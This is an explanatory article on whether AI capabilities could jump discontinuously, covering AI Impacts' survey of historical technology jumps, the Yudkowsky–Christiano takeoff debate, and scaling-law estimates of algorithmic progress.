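# How AI capabilities could jump: new training methods, thresholds of scale, and AI that improves its own training

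## What counts as a discontinuity

On many broad measures, artificial intelligence (AI) has improved quickly but regularly enough for researchers to extrapolate from past results. A discontinuity is an advance that puts a measure of capability well above the extrapolation of its past trend. It might come from a much better training method, an increase in scale that brings a new kind of ability, or an AI system that finds improvements to its own training. Researchers disagree about how likely any of this is, partly because people use "jump" for a sudden leap, for a lasting rise in the pace of progress, and for growth that is just very fast.

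### How developers train and measure a model

The systems discussed here are mostly large language models, networks that take in and produce text using a great many adjustable numbers called parameters. The first and broadest stage of building one is pre-training. The model processes an enormous amount of text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every word that might come next. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the word that did come next.

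The usual penalty for each prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct word. The penalty is 0.69 if that probability was 50% and 2.30 if it was 10%. The average penalty over a text is called the loss, and pre-training is the process of reducing it.

Reinforcement learning (RL) usually comes later. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. The grader can be a simple program that checks answers to mathematics problems.

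Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, abbreviated FLOP, used to train a model. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss from compute, model size or the amount of data. Developers fit one to small, cheap training runs and use it to estimate the loss of a large run before paying for it. Loss does not directly measure what a model can do, so researchers also use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, such as programming problems or exam questions, with a rule for scoring the answers. Benchmark scores can rise unevenly while loss falls smoothly, and some abilities seem to be absent in smaller models and present in larger ones.

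Scale is only one source of progress. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that developers kept training larger models through 2025, but also made significant gains with techniques that let a system use more computing power on intermediate steps before it answers. Those gains were clearest in mathematics, coding and science.

### Measuring a jump in years

The research group AI Impacts has given "discontinuity" a measurable sense. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work), it sizes a discontinuity by the years of past progress that the same improvement would have taken. The group's *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the calculation:

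size in years = (new value − last value) ÷ past yearly rate − years elapsed

Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, and a new invention now takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate. It took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

The subtraction at the end means that if nothing happens for a century and then a century's expected progress arrives at once, the discontinuity has size zero, since the jump only catches up with the earlier trend. AI Impacts also excludes the first entry on any new measure. For example, the first scooter of a new brand takes the number of such scooters from zero to one, which would count as infinitely many years of progress but is of no interest.

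AI Impacts reports discontinuities of ten years or more, and classes those of a hundred years or more as large. A ten-year threshold suits a survey of centuries of technology, but it is too high for most questions about AI. A model even two years ahead of its trend could arrive before anyone had built the tests for it.

Computer chess shows how the method works on real data. The Swedish Chess Computer Association plays programs against one another and publishes their Elo ratings, a scale on which a 100-point lead means an expected score of about 64%. AI Impacts read these ratings as showing a discontinuity in 2007, equal to a little over five years of earlier progress. Its page *Historic trends in chess AI*, which takes the best program at the end of each year and assumes a straight-line trend, puts the jump in 2008 and its size at four years of progress. AI Impacts says that it extrapolates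 by judgement, and the difference between its two readings gives some idea of how much that judgement matters.

Two famous events in computer chess produced no discontinuity of ten years or more in the ratings. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In 2006 the program Rybka 1.2 reached 2902 on the Swedish list, passing the highest human rating, Kasparov's 2851, as AI Impacts records in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*. A steady trend will eventually cross a threshold people care about, and the crossing can make headlines even if the trend has not changed.

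### Jumps, changes of slope and fast growth

A change of slope is a lasting change in the rate of progress, with no sudden jump. Fast smooth growth has no break. The invented scores below start from the same two values.

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discontinuity | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 90 | 100 | 110 | 120 |
| Change of slope | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 70 | 100 | 130 | 160 |
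| Fast smooth growth | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 320 | 640 | 1,280 |

In the top row, the score gains 50 points in year 5, when the earlier trend would have added 10. That is five years of progress in one year, so the discontinuity is four years. The score then grows at its old pace and stays four years ahead of the earlier trend.

With a change of slope, the score rises 30 points in year 5, which puts it only two years ahead of the old line. But the lead keeps growing, and by year 8 the score is 160 instead of 80, eight years ahead. No single year looks dramatic, but the change of slope matters more for anything that depends on where capabilities end up.

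In year 5, nobody could tell a small jump from the start of a faster trend, because a score of 70 could equally be either. As a rule of thumb, AI Impacts keeps the old trend after one surprise and starts a new, faster one after two in a row. A jump and a faster trend can also occur together. In the group's *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), the record temperature for superconductors jumped by 140 years' worth of progress with one material in 1987, and its yearly rise went from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin.

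The bottom row doubles every year. It has no discontinuity relative to an exponential trend, even though it ends far above the other two rows. Measured against a straight line, it would have a discontinuity every year. By year 7 the score has risen by an average of 105 points a year, so the 640 points gained in year 8 would count as about six years of progress in one. The choice of trend also matters with real data. AI Impacts found repeated discontinuities in the size of Royal Navy warships when it assumed linear or exponential growth, but none of more than ten years' progress when it fitted a hyperbola, a curve whose growth rate keeps rising.

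### What goes on the axes

Whether something counts as a discontinuity can depend on the choice of measure as much as on the choice of curve. AI Impacts estimates that nuclear weapons represented about 7,000 years of progress in energy released per unit of weight, but they did not clearly improve energy released per dollar.

Economic incentives give a reason to expect such splits. AI Impacts uses the example of a gun that would become a hundred times more useful if its bullets passed 500 metres a second. Makers whose guns reached only 100 metres a second would pay almost a hundred times more to reach 500, and buyers would get a much better gun at a much higher price. Bullet speed would jump, but value for money would barely change. AI Impacts offers this as theory and does not know how well history supports it. If it holds, technical measures of AI should jump more often than economic ones.

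Whether progress looks like a jump also depends on the chart's horizontal axis. The 2008 chess jump came when the association behind the Swedish rating list moved some programs from a 1,200 MHz computer to a much faster one, just as a strong new program, Deep Rybka 3, entered the list. The average program gained about 120 points at that moment, according to a 2013 report by Katja Grace that AI Impacts quotes. Two other rating lists, which had not changed their hardware, also showed large jumps around then, so the new software was a real advance. But part of the jump on the Swedish list came from faster machines, and that part would shrink or disappear on a chart of rating against computing power.

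The same question arises for AI as a whole. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind base much of their approach on what they call approximate continuity, the assumption that general capabilities will grow fairly smoothly, without large jumps, relative to computing power, research effort and data. They do not assume that progress will be smooth from year to year.

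Whether a jump counts as a discontinuity can depend on whether progress is measured against time or research effort. Suppose every doubling of research effort adds 5 points to some score, and effort doubles every year, so the score rises 5 points a year. Then AI systems take over much of the research, and effort grows sixteenfold in one year. Those four doublings add 20 points, which is four years of progress in one year but still 5 points per doubling of effort. A company that suddenly spent sixteen times the usual compute on a single model could likewise produce a jump over time but not relative to compute. A new method that added 20 extra points with the same compute and research effort would break the trend whether progress was measured against time or against those inputs.

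Shah and colleagues' assumption of approximate continuity allows sudden improvements, provided that they are not too large (no leap from incapable to reliable in one step), too frequent, or too general. They argue for it partly from the rarity of big jumps in other technologies and partly from AI's own record. They cite Owen (2024), which found that researchers could extrapolate scores on broad benchmarks across a tenfold increase in compute with errors of up to 20 percentage points. Errors of that size are compatible with the assumption, which only has to exclude leaps from near chance to near mastery, but they mean that performance is only loosely predictable. Shah and colleagues call the evidence for their assumption relatively robust, and add that a large enough change of paradigm would force them to rethink the whole approach.

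Discontinuities matter because developers prepare for dangerous abilities by forecasting them. They test current models, estimate when a later one will be able to do something like carry out a serious cyberattack, and try to have safeguards ready by then. If a model turned out far more capable than forecast, its safeguards would have been built for a weaker one. Shah and colleagues argue that the less predictable the improvements are, the wider the safety margin has to be, until protection becomes impractical. They also describe a jump that no developer would control, in which an outsider finds a technique that makes a model already on sale much more capable, giving all its users abilities that nobody has tested.

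A jump could also put one company or government far ahead of everyone else. Grace (2018), in *Will AI see sudden progress?*, thought a small group might take over the world without a step change in technology, but that this was less likely than with one.

Continuity with respect to inputs does not by itself guarantee time to react. If AI research labour multiplies within weeks, several years' worth of progress could happen in a short time without violating the continuity assumption. Shah and colleagues reply that AI systems would by then be doing much of the safety work as well, so preparation would speed up along with capability. That requires AI labour to be about as useful for safety as for capability, and developers to use it for safety.

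### Three ways it could happen

The main arguments for expecting a discontinuity are older than today's language models. In late 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, set out five sources of discontinuity while debating the subject with the economist Robin Hanson. His post *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (Yudkowsky, 2008) covered the first three, and *Recursion, Magic* added two more a day later. "Magic" was his name for whatever a smarter mind might find that people cannot foresee, and it does not describe a mechanism. The other four correspond fairly well to the routes researchers discuss now.

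**A better training method.** Someone finds a way to get a much more capable model out of the same compute. This is close to what Yudkowsky meant by insight, a piece of knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve, as Newton's calculus did. Shah and colleagues grant that a radically different technique could follow its own scaling law and start well above existing methods, but they think this is unlikely. Thousands of researchers are working on many separate parts of the problem, so a breakthrough in one part tends to leave the others as bottlenecks.

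With a **threshold of scale**, the method stays the same and the model grows until it has every ingredient that some ability requires. Yudkowsky's cascades, in which one improvement opens the way to the next, work similarly. His example was human evolution, in which humans came to differ only modestly from chimpanzees in biology but developed language, writing and cities. In *Hard Takeoff*, also from 2008, he inferred that general intelligence may have a critical threshold, like a machine that becomes far more powerful "once the last gear is added", though he called the evidence only a light suggestion. AI Impacts objects that evolution was not selecting for what humans are good at, so the speed of human progress may be a poor guide to a field that pursues intelligence directly. Shah and colleagues find threshold arguments the most compelling of those for future discontinuities, but still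 expect the effect to be minimal.

**AI that improves its own training.** Yudkowsky split this into cycles, where a process's output feeds back in as input, and recursion, where the improver improves itself. He illustrated cycles with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in December 1942. Its behaviour depended on k, the average number of further fissions caused by the neutrons from one fission. At k = 0.9994, a single fission leads to 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9994), or about 1,670, fissions in all before the chain dies out. With one more layer of uranium and graphite, Fermi's pile reached k = 1.0006, where there is no such limit. The neutron intensity doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, growing about 16,000-fold.

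Most self-improvement falls short of a discontinuity. Yudkowsky imagined running a compiler, a program that translates and speeds up other programs, on its own code. Suppose the first pass makes it 20% faster and it uses the time saved to search for more shortcuts. The total gain rises to 24%, then 24.8%, and levels off at 25%, because each round adds only a fifth as much as the one before. EURISKO, a program Douglas Lenat built in the 1980s, could rewrite the rules it used to rewrite its rules, but it also ran out of improvements.

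A self-improvement loop past the threshold for self-sustaining growth would not strictly be a discontinuity, as AI Impacts points out, because each step would be only a little faster than the last. The neutron count in Fermi's reactor did not jump; its slope changed as its growth rate went from negative to positive, and it then grew smoothly and exponentially, though very fast. Shah and colleagues likewise accept that cycles and recursion could drastically accelerate progress in calendar time, and deny only that capabilities would jump relative to research effort.

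## How often technologies have jumped, and what caused the jumps

Between 2015 and 2020, AI Impacts searched the history of technology for sudden jumps in progress, to estimate roughly how often to expect one in AI. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reported ten events that each put some measure more than a hundred years ahead of a clear past trend. Another 53 events produced smaller or less certain jumps.

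### How the researchers chose and measured trends

The group started from about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped. According to AI Impacts' account of the method, some came from questions on Facebook and Quora, others from a cash bounty or from image searches for graphs with abrupt turns. Around fifty suggestions remain unexamined or unfinished. Where the researchers could find historical data, they picked one or more measures for each technology, and ended up with 38 trends (37 according to Grace's introduction) in about 21 areas. They left out measures that would jump for uninteresting reasons, such as the number of live fish in Times Square.

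For each new record, AI Impacts calculated how many years ahead of the past trend it was, assuming that earlier progress had been linear or exponential unless it very clearly had not. The researchers called a jump robust if they judged that it clearly broke with the past trend. They counted 88 jumps of ten years or more but rated only 20 as robust. Two cotton gins, from 1747 and 1788, each look more than a thousand years ahead of their time, but the records are so thin that the researchers may not know about the machines in between.

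The 88 jumps came from 63 events, because one event can break several trends. Five events, including the Eiffel Tower, produced robust jumps of ten to a hundred years. For another 48, the earlier trend was too unclear to call the jump robust. The remaining ten are below.

| Year | Event | Measure | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| c. 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Tallest structure | over 1,000 |
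| 1858 | SS Great Eastern, a steamship | Largest ship | about 400 |
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| 1918 | Paris Gun, German artillery | Greatest altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
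| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| 1945 | Nuclear weapons | Explosive energy per unit of weight | about 7,000 |
| 1957 | First intercontinental ballistic missile | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| 1987 | YBa2Cu3O7, a ceramic | Highest temperature of a superconductor | 140 |

### New principles, thresholds and very large projects

Nuclear weapons came from a new physical principle. Over roughly a thousand years, explosives had gone from about half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to about twice as powerful, doubling about once every 500 years. An early atomic bomb was about 4,500 times as powerful as its own weight of TNT. At the old pace, those 11 further doublings would have taken about 5,600 years. AI Impacts, using fuller data, estimates about 7,000 years.

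AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* attributes the jump in explosives to the enormous gap between the energy of nuclear reactions and that of chemical ones. Any weapon that used nuclear energy would have been far ahead of TNT. People often credit the chain reaction instead, which needs a critical mass of material and so has a threshold. The project was also unusual. Grace notes that physicists seem to have understood the possibility only when it was already worth pursuing on a huge scale, and that the United States then spent about $23 billion in 2018 money.

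Early nuclear bombs were not clearly cheaper than conventional explosives of the same power. AI Impacts estimates that an additional bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent in 1946, compared with about $10,400 for a ton of TNT, both in 2014 dollars. The TNT figure understates the cost of a conventional bomb because it leaves out the cost of turning the explosive into one.

The jump in superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance below some temperature, came from a new class of material. Physicists had mostly worked with metals and alloys, and the leading theory seemed to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at 35 kelvin. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature*, that was 26 years ahead of the trend, though Grace did not consider this jump robust. A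 year later, researchers following up the discovery found a related ceramic that superconducted at 93 kelvin. At the earlier pace of 0.41 kelvin a year, the extra 58 kelvin would have taken 141 years instead of one, so the second ceramic was 140 years ahead of the trend.

Temperatures then kept rising much faster than before. Grace saw sharp changes of slope in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those, at least one of the changes coincided with a discontinuity. She describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If the pattern is real, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

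Telegraphs already worked on land, but the transatlantic telegraph had to cross a threshold of distance, because a cable that stopped halfway across the ocean would have carried no messages to America. When the first complete cable worked, in August 1858, the time to send a short message fell from more than a week to hours. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* adds that measuring only messages across the Atlantic made a jump more likely, since this excluded fast signalling methods that worked only over land. The first cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would still have arrived sooner by ship.

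That cable failed within weeks, and eight years passed before another one worked. Cyrus West Field, an American businessman, led all five attempts and kept raising money after the public had lost confidence. Grace thinks his persistence may have brought fast communication forward by years, though it would not have changed the size of the jump much.

Aeroplanes show how a threshold can turn gradual progress into a sudden jump. The Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane had a top speed of 30 miles an hour, about what the fastest ocean liner averaged in 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic at that speed, it would have been only six years ahead of the ships. But early aeroplanes flew only hundreds of feet. By 1919, when one could fly the roughly 1,600 miles across the Atlantic without stopping, aeroplanes had become much faster, so all of that improvement showed up in the transatlantic speed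 record at once.

The first intercontinental missile was an even clearer case. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it must travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic. Aircraft were much slower, so the record was bound to jump when a missile first had the range. Grace points out that someone tracking rocket speeds could have predicted this. AI forecasters might likewise anticipate some jumps by tracking the separate abilities that a task requires, if they know which ones are missing.

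One ambitious project can produce a discontinuity without changing the longer trend. Isambard Kingdom Brunel, the engineer of the SS Great Eastern, used no new principle to build a ship that weighed about five times as much as any before it. As far as Grace could tell, he built it because he thought it would be good. The ship lost money for years and never filled its holds, and nobody built a larger one for about forty years.

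### What base rate the survey can support

About 32% of the trends had at least one robust jump of a century or more. On average, a trend had 0.001 of these jumps a year, and they accounted for 14% of its total progress. At that rate, a single trend has about a 1% chance of such a jump in any decade, and a group of twenty independent trends has about an 18% chance of at least one. A jump somewhere in a large group of trends is therefore much less surprising than a jump in one trend chosen beforehand.

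AI Impacts regards its figures as a loose upper bound, because it deliberately looked for trends that might have jumped. But the true rate could be higher in some periods, because the group often examined only part of a trend's history. Most of the jumps it found also happened after 1800, so long earlier stretches with few known jumps and poor data lower the yearly average. Grace came away thinking that jumps were more common than she had believed. In an older assessment of AI, written when it had verified only about five cases, the group called the base rate "extremely low".

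Discontinuities were much more common in some kinds of measure than in others. Grace separated features of a product, such as a ship's size, from measures closer to its purpose or value. The 16 trends in product features averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, counting the less robust ones, and the other 22 averaged 0.7. The Paris Gun illustrates why features might jump more. It fired shells 25 miles up, when the previous record known to AI Impacts was about one mile. But it was inaccurate and carried little explosive, and the German army mainly wanted to frighten Parisians. Perhaps gunmakers could have reached such heights earlier but had no reason to try.

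The three measures of overall value had no discontinuities, as the economic argument for smooth progress would predict. But three is a very small sample, and these were also the hardest to measure. Some famous inventions didn't produce a jump either. Penicillin, for example, did not produce a ten-year discontinuity in deaths from syphilis in the United States. *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (AI Impacts, 2020) also found no such discontinuity between 1840 and 2015 in how much information cables could carry and how far. AI Impacts says the page contains uncorrected errors that are unlikely to affect this conclusion.

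Only two of the trends, chess and image recognition, concerned AI, and neither had a discontinuity of ten years or more. In image recognition, the 2012 network AlexNet was a few years ahead of a trend based on just two years of competition results.

Base rates from slow technologies are hard to apply to fast ones. The atomic bomb's 11 doublings counted as thousands of years of progress because explosives had improved so slowly. For an AI measure that doubles every year, the same proportional gain would be 11 years of progress. The survey gives good reason to doubt that any particular measure of AI will jump by a century's worth of progress, but almost no guidance on jumps of two to nine years, which it did not count.

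### The argument for gradual progress

Paul Christiano, who researches how to make AI systems do what people intend, made the best-known general argument that AI will advance smoothly. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes him as Robin Hanson's successor on the gradualist side of the debate. Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* is about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from having modest effects to transforming the world.

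Christiano expects what he calls a slow takeoff, in which world economic output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Even this would require growth of about 19% a year over those four years, compared with about 3% now.

He summarises his case in *Arguments about fast takeoff*. A worse version of something is easier to build, so it usually comes first. A slightly worse version of a very powerful AI would have almost as large an effect. The world should therefore already be changing dramatically before the most powerful systems arrive. He thinks this reasoning has a great historical track record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

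Competition makes the argument stronger. Christiano argues that if a company could raise enough money to build an AI capable of taking over the world, someone else would almost certainly have found it worthwhile to spend half as much six months earlier on an AI that could only transform the world, and to collect the profits in the meantime. AI Impacts similarly argues that if adding computing power were a cheap way to get much better AI, developers would already have done it, unless the opportunity appeared suddenly. This would happen, for example, if a new method could immediately use a large stock of available compute, known as a compute overhang.

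This leaves room for jumps in neglected fields, where one well-funded team can get far ahead of the few others working on a problem. Christiano expected that by the time AI systems became transformative, developers would be spending too much for any one team to get that far ahead of the rest of the industry.

### Yudkowsky's replies

Yudkowsky answered the essay in September 2021, in conversations organised by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. He agreed that a worse version of a technology nearly always exists beforehand, but denied that it has to be nearly as useful. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their aeroplane, but none was a powered machine that merely flew more slowly. Fermi's reactor was almost able to sustain a chain reaction an hour before it did so. He could not think of a cryptocurrency that, a year before Bitcoin, had 95% of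 its ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions.

These examples show that the last part of a design can matter far more than its share of the work, but its effects on the world can take years to appear. After the Wright brothers' first powered flight, aeroplanes needed another 16 years of improvement to beat ships' transatlantic speed record. Whether there is time to react depends on how long this period of improvement lasts. Yudkowsky thinks AI could get through it much faster than aviation did, by running on more computers and improving its own design.

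He also complained that people can make almost any event look gradual afterwards by finding some quantity that changed smoothly. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, had many technical precursors, but Yudkowsky argued that its playing strength was no less of a break with the past. Christiano thought he was exaggerating the break and suggested comparing strength with research spending instead, though he admitted that he did not know the history in much detail. Yudkowsky predicted that if a surge in spending turned out to explain the jump, Christiano would say that no such surge could happen in an industry already spending all it could afford.

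AI Impacts' results support the complaint about hindsight. The Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbola, a curve that nobody would have assumed by default. Choosing after the fact can also help people who expect jumps, since they can pick a narrow measure like the speed of a 140-character message across one ocean. The fair test is to choose the measure and the curve in advance. Christiano offered to bet on developments up to 2025 for roughly this reason. He expected programming assistants to get gradually less bad and to speed up programming considerably before anything more dramatic happened. Yudkowsky expected Codex, an early programming model from OpenAI, to improve in several jumps.

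They also disagreed about what to measure. Yudkowsky rejected economic output as a measure because he expected regulation and slow adoption to keep it near its usual path, however capable AI became in the laboratory. On that view, nobody could tell from steady economic growth whether a discontinuity was coming.

### The disputed precedent of human evolution

Yudkowsky cited human evolution as a precedent in 2008, but whether it is one is still disputed. The human brain is roughly three times the size of a chimpanzee's, a small difference next to the gap in what the two species have achieved. If extra brain tissue was the main difference, a modest increase in the size of an AI system could make it far more capable.

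Yudkowsky puts more weight on how widely human intelligence applies. Natural selection shaped it for tasks such as making flint axes and outwitting other people, but once people had writing and science, it was also enough for nuclear engineering. He concludes that a fairly small change to a brain can produce a huge range of abilities at once.

Christiano, like AI Impacts, replies that evolution was not selecting for any of this. *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* summarises his argument that evolution favours whatever improves fitness in the current environment, and intelligence only when it helps. A process can improve steadily at what it selects for while some other quality rises suddenly. AI developers do want useful general ability, so they should reach a weak form of it early and improve it from there. AI Impacts infers that someone who set out to produce human-like achievements should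 be able to get a somewhat weaker form of them from a brain the size of a chimpanzee's.

Yudkowsky thought it very plausible that AI would first become general in a weaker form than humans did. But developers could then give the new system a hundred times as much computing power, which evolution could never do for an ape that showed early promise. He also argued that if general intelligence evolved without being a goal, and without many added genes, then such a step must be available to AI designers too.

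In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, AI researcher Richard Ngo examined Christiano's reply and ended up only slightly more inclined to expect a very fast takeoff. A comment on his post, *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them much better at accumulating culture?*, accepts that such changes probably existed. Evolution could have missed them because it selects for immediate fitness, which culture may barely improve at first. It is unclear whether AI developers, who can plan ahead, would overlook equally simple and powerful changes.

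Culture also weakens the comparison between brain size and achievement. AI Impacts doubts that people owe their success mainly to superior individual intelligence, because language lets whole groups share and keep inventions. In *any rebuttals of christiano and ai impacts on takeoff speeds*, one contributor suggests that early humans may have had similar potential to modern people, who achieve far more because they grow up with better tools and other people's insights. Much of the gap with chimpanzees therefore opened after the human brain had reached its present size, over thousands of years, which is gradual by human standards but almost instant by evolutionary ones.

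A language model learns much of this accumulated knowledge during pre-training. If culture made most of the difference, AI may already have taken much of the step that separated humans from other apes. If general reasoning made the difference, as Yudkowsky believes, a similar step could still lie ahead. Evolution provides only one example of such a step, and that example doesn't show how quickly engineers would take it if they were trying to.

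## How a better training method becomes a jump in capability

Nobody can rerun human evolution to find out how much a small change to the brain was worth. With a language model, researchers can run that kind of test. They train it once with the old method and once with the new one, and compare the results. The comparison rests on a scaling law, which in its simplest form is

L(C) = E + A·C^(−a)

Here L is the loss and C is the training compute in FLOP. E is the part of the loss that no amount of training can remove, because text is never completely predictable. The rest, A·C^(−a), is the removable part. A sets its size, and the exponent a sets how quickly it shrinks as compute grows. Researchers find A and a by fitting the formula to past training runs.

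These exponents are small, so adding compute alone reduces the loss very slowly. If a is 0.05, ten times as much compute reduces the removable loss by only 11%, and halving that loss takes about a million times as much compute.

### Constant gains and gains that grow with scale

The simplest kind of improvement has the same effect as multiplying compute by a constant. If a new method is ten times as efficient, a training run of any size reaches the loss that the old method would have reached with ten times the compute. This factor of ten is called the compute multiplier. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the compute multipliers of all such improvements since some reference date.

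A method can also raise the exponent, and then its advantage grows with scale. Suppose a rises from 0.050 to 0.055 while A and E stay the same. The old method matches the new one when

A·C_old^(−0.050) = A·C^(−0.055)

This gives C_old = C^1.1, so the multiplier, C_old ÷ C, is C^0.1. The multiplier is 100 for a run of 10^20 FLOP and 316 for a run of 10^25 FLOP.

Keeping A the same makes the arithmetic easy but exaggerates the gain, because the two curves then meet at 1 FLOP and the new method is far ahead at any size anyone would train. A real method may start out behind the old one. If the curves meet at 10^18 FLOP, the multiplier is (C ÷ 10^18)^0.1, which is much smaller.

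| Compute of the new run (FLOP) | Constant tenfold gain | Better exponent, same A | Better exponent, curves meet at 10^18 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 10 | 63 | 1 |
| 10^20 | 10 | 100 | 1.6 |
| 10^22 | 10 | 158 | 2.5 |
| 10^25 | 10 | 316 | 5 |

In the last column, a researcher who tried the new method at 10^17 FLOP would find it slightly worse than the old one and might drop it.

### How many years a multiplier is worth

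Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year, and better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by two-thirds each year. Effective compute then grows fifteenfold a year. A new method that multiplies effective compute by another ten would put a model about 0.85 years ahead of that trend (ln 10 ÷ ln 15). A two-year jump would need a multiplier of 225. A ten-year jump, the smallest that AI Impacts reported in its survey of technologies, would need about 6 × 10^11.

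A given gain equals fewer years of usual progress when that progress is faster. If compute stopped growing and methods still improved threefold a year, the same tenfold gain would equal 2.1 years of progress. If methods improved tenfold a year and compute still grew fivefold, it would equal about seven months.

A better exponent makes effective compute grow faster, because the multiplier keeps growing as long as compute does. With compute growing fivefold a year, a multiplier of C^0.1 grows by a factor of 5^0.1, or 1.17, every year, so effective compute would grow about 17.6-fold a year instead of fifteenfold. Effective compute can also jump when developers adopt the method, if training runs are already large enough that the multiplier is well above one.

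These estimates are based on effective compute, and a year's growth in effective compute may not produce a year's growth in capability. Benchmark results allow a rough check. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability, on which the best models gained about 0.55 units a year. It also examines three generations of Meta's Llama models, each of which included several sizes trained in the same way. Ten times as much compute added between 0.28 and 0.46 units, depending on the generation. A tenfold multiplier would therefore be worth between six and ten months of progress at the frontier, a little less than the calculation from effective compute suggests.

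### How fast methods usually improve

The threefold yearly improvement in methods goes back to Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered results for 231 models published between 2012 and 2023 and used a scaling law that separates the size of the model from the amount of data:

L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

Training compute is roughly 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. The researchers assumed that parameters and tokens each became more effective by a fixed percentage every year, and estimated the percentages that best fitted the data. They found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

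This trend looks smooth partly because the model assumes a fixed yearly rate, so it cannot show whether the gains came steadily or in a few large steps. When Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues let the rate change once, they found clearly faster progress after the start of 2017 than before, but placing the change in other years made little difference. They calculated that methods improved about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023, but no comparison in their data directly showed even a 10,000-fold gain.

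Their method also assumes that all developers have equally good techniques at any given time. Another researcher, Parker Whitfill, argued that this could badly distort the result. Epoch AI, the research group that several of the study's authors belonged to, wrote in its review *The least understood driver of AI progress* that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower.

Newer estimates are mostly higher, but no more precise. In a December 2025 study, Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated that required compute falls sixfold a year, but their estimates from three Llama generations ranged from no improvement to fiftyfold. When they tracked the models with the best methods instead of the most capable models, their central estimate rose to ninefold. For all of these figures, the researchers assumed that a method helps small and large models equally, which they did not have enough data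 to test. Epoch AI's own best guess, which includes the later stages of training, is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

Some of the highest estimates measure how fast later models catch up with earlier ones. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) compared models from 2023 to 2025 and found that the compute needed to match an existing level of capability fell 16- to 60-fold a year. A commenter on LessWrong objected that Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3 drove the result, because their developers had used unusually large amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could match them with much less. Catching up also benefits from distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities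 with about 3% of the larger model's training compute. That saving depends on the larger model already existing, so it is weak evidence of how fast the frontier can move.

Better algorithms also reduce the cost of running a finished model, which is separate from the cost of training it. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found an improvement of about threefold a year from better algorithms, after removing the effects of cheaper hardware and competition. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 blog post, argues that this does not confirm the threefold estimate for training, because the post attributes the fall in running costs mainly to distillation.

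### Which improvements mattered

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested individual improvements to see where the gains came from. They used ablation, which means removing one component from a system and measuring how much worse it gets. In a small Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, they replaced the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters), the way of representing word order and several other parts, then measured how much more compute the network needed to reach the same loss. Most of the changes increased the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

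The gains also overlapped. If the separate gains had multiplied, a modern Transformer would have been 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the main type of language network before 2017. When the researchers tested the improvements together, it was only 7.9 times as efficient. Even after including published estimates for improvements they had not tested, they got a total gain of less than 100 times for small models, compared with the earlier estimate of 22,000.

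Scale could explain much of the difference. The team trained LSTMs and Transformers of various sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted a scaling law to each kind. The LSTM's exponent was 0.067 and the modern Transformer's was 0.093. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a removable loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. A Transformer built with 2017-era components had an exponent of 0.089, so the refinements since then barely changed how the network scaled.

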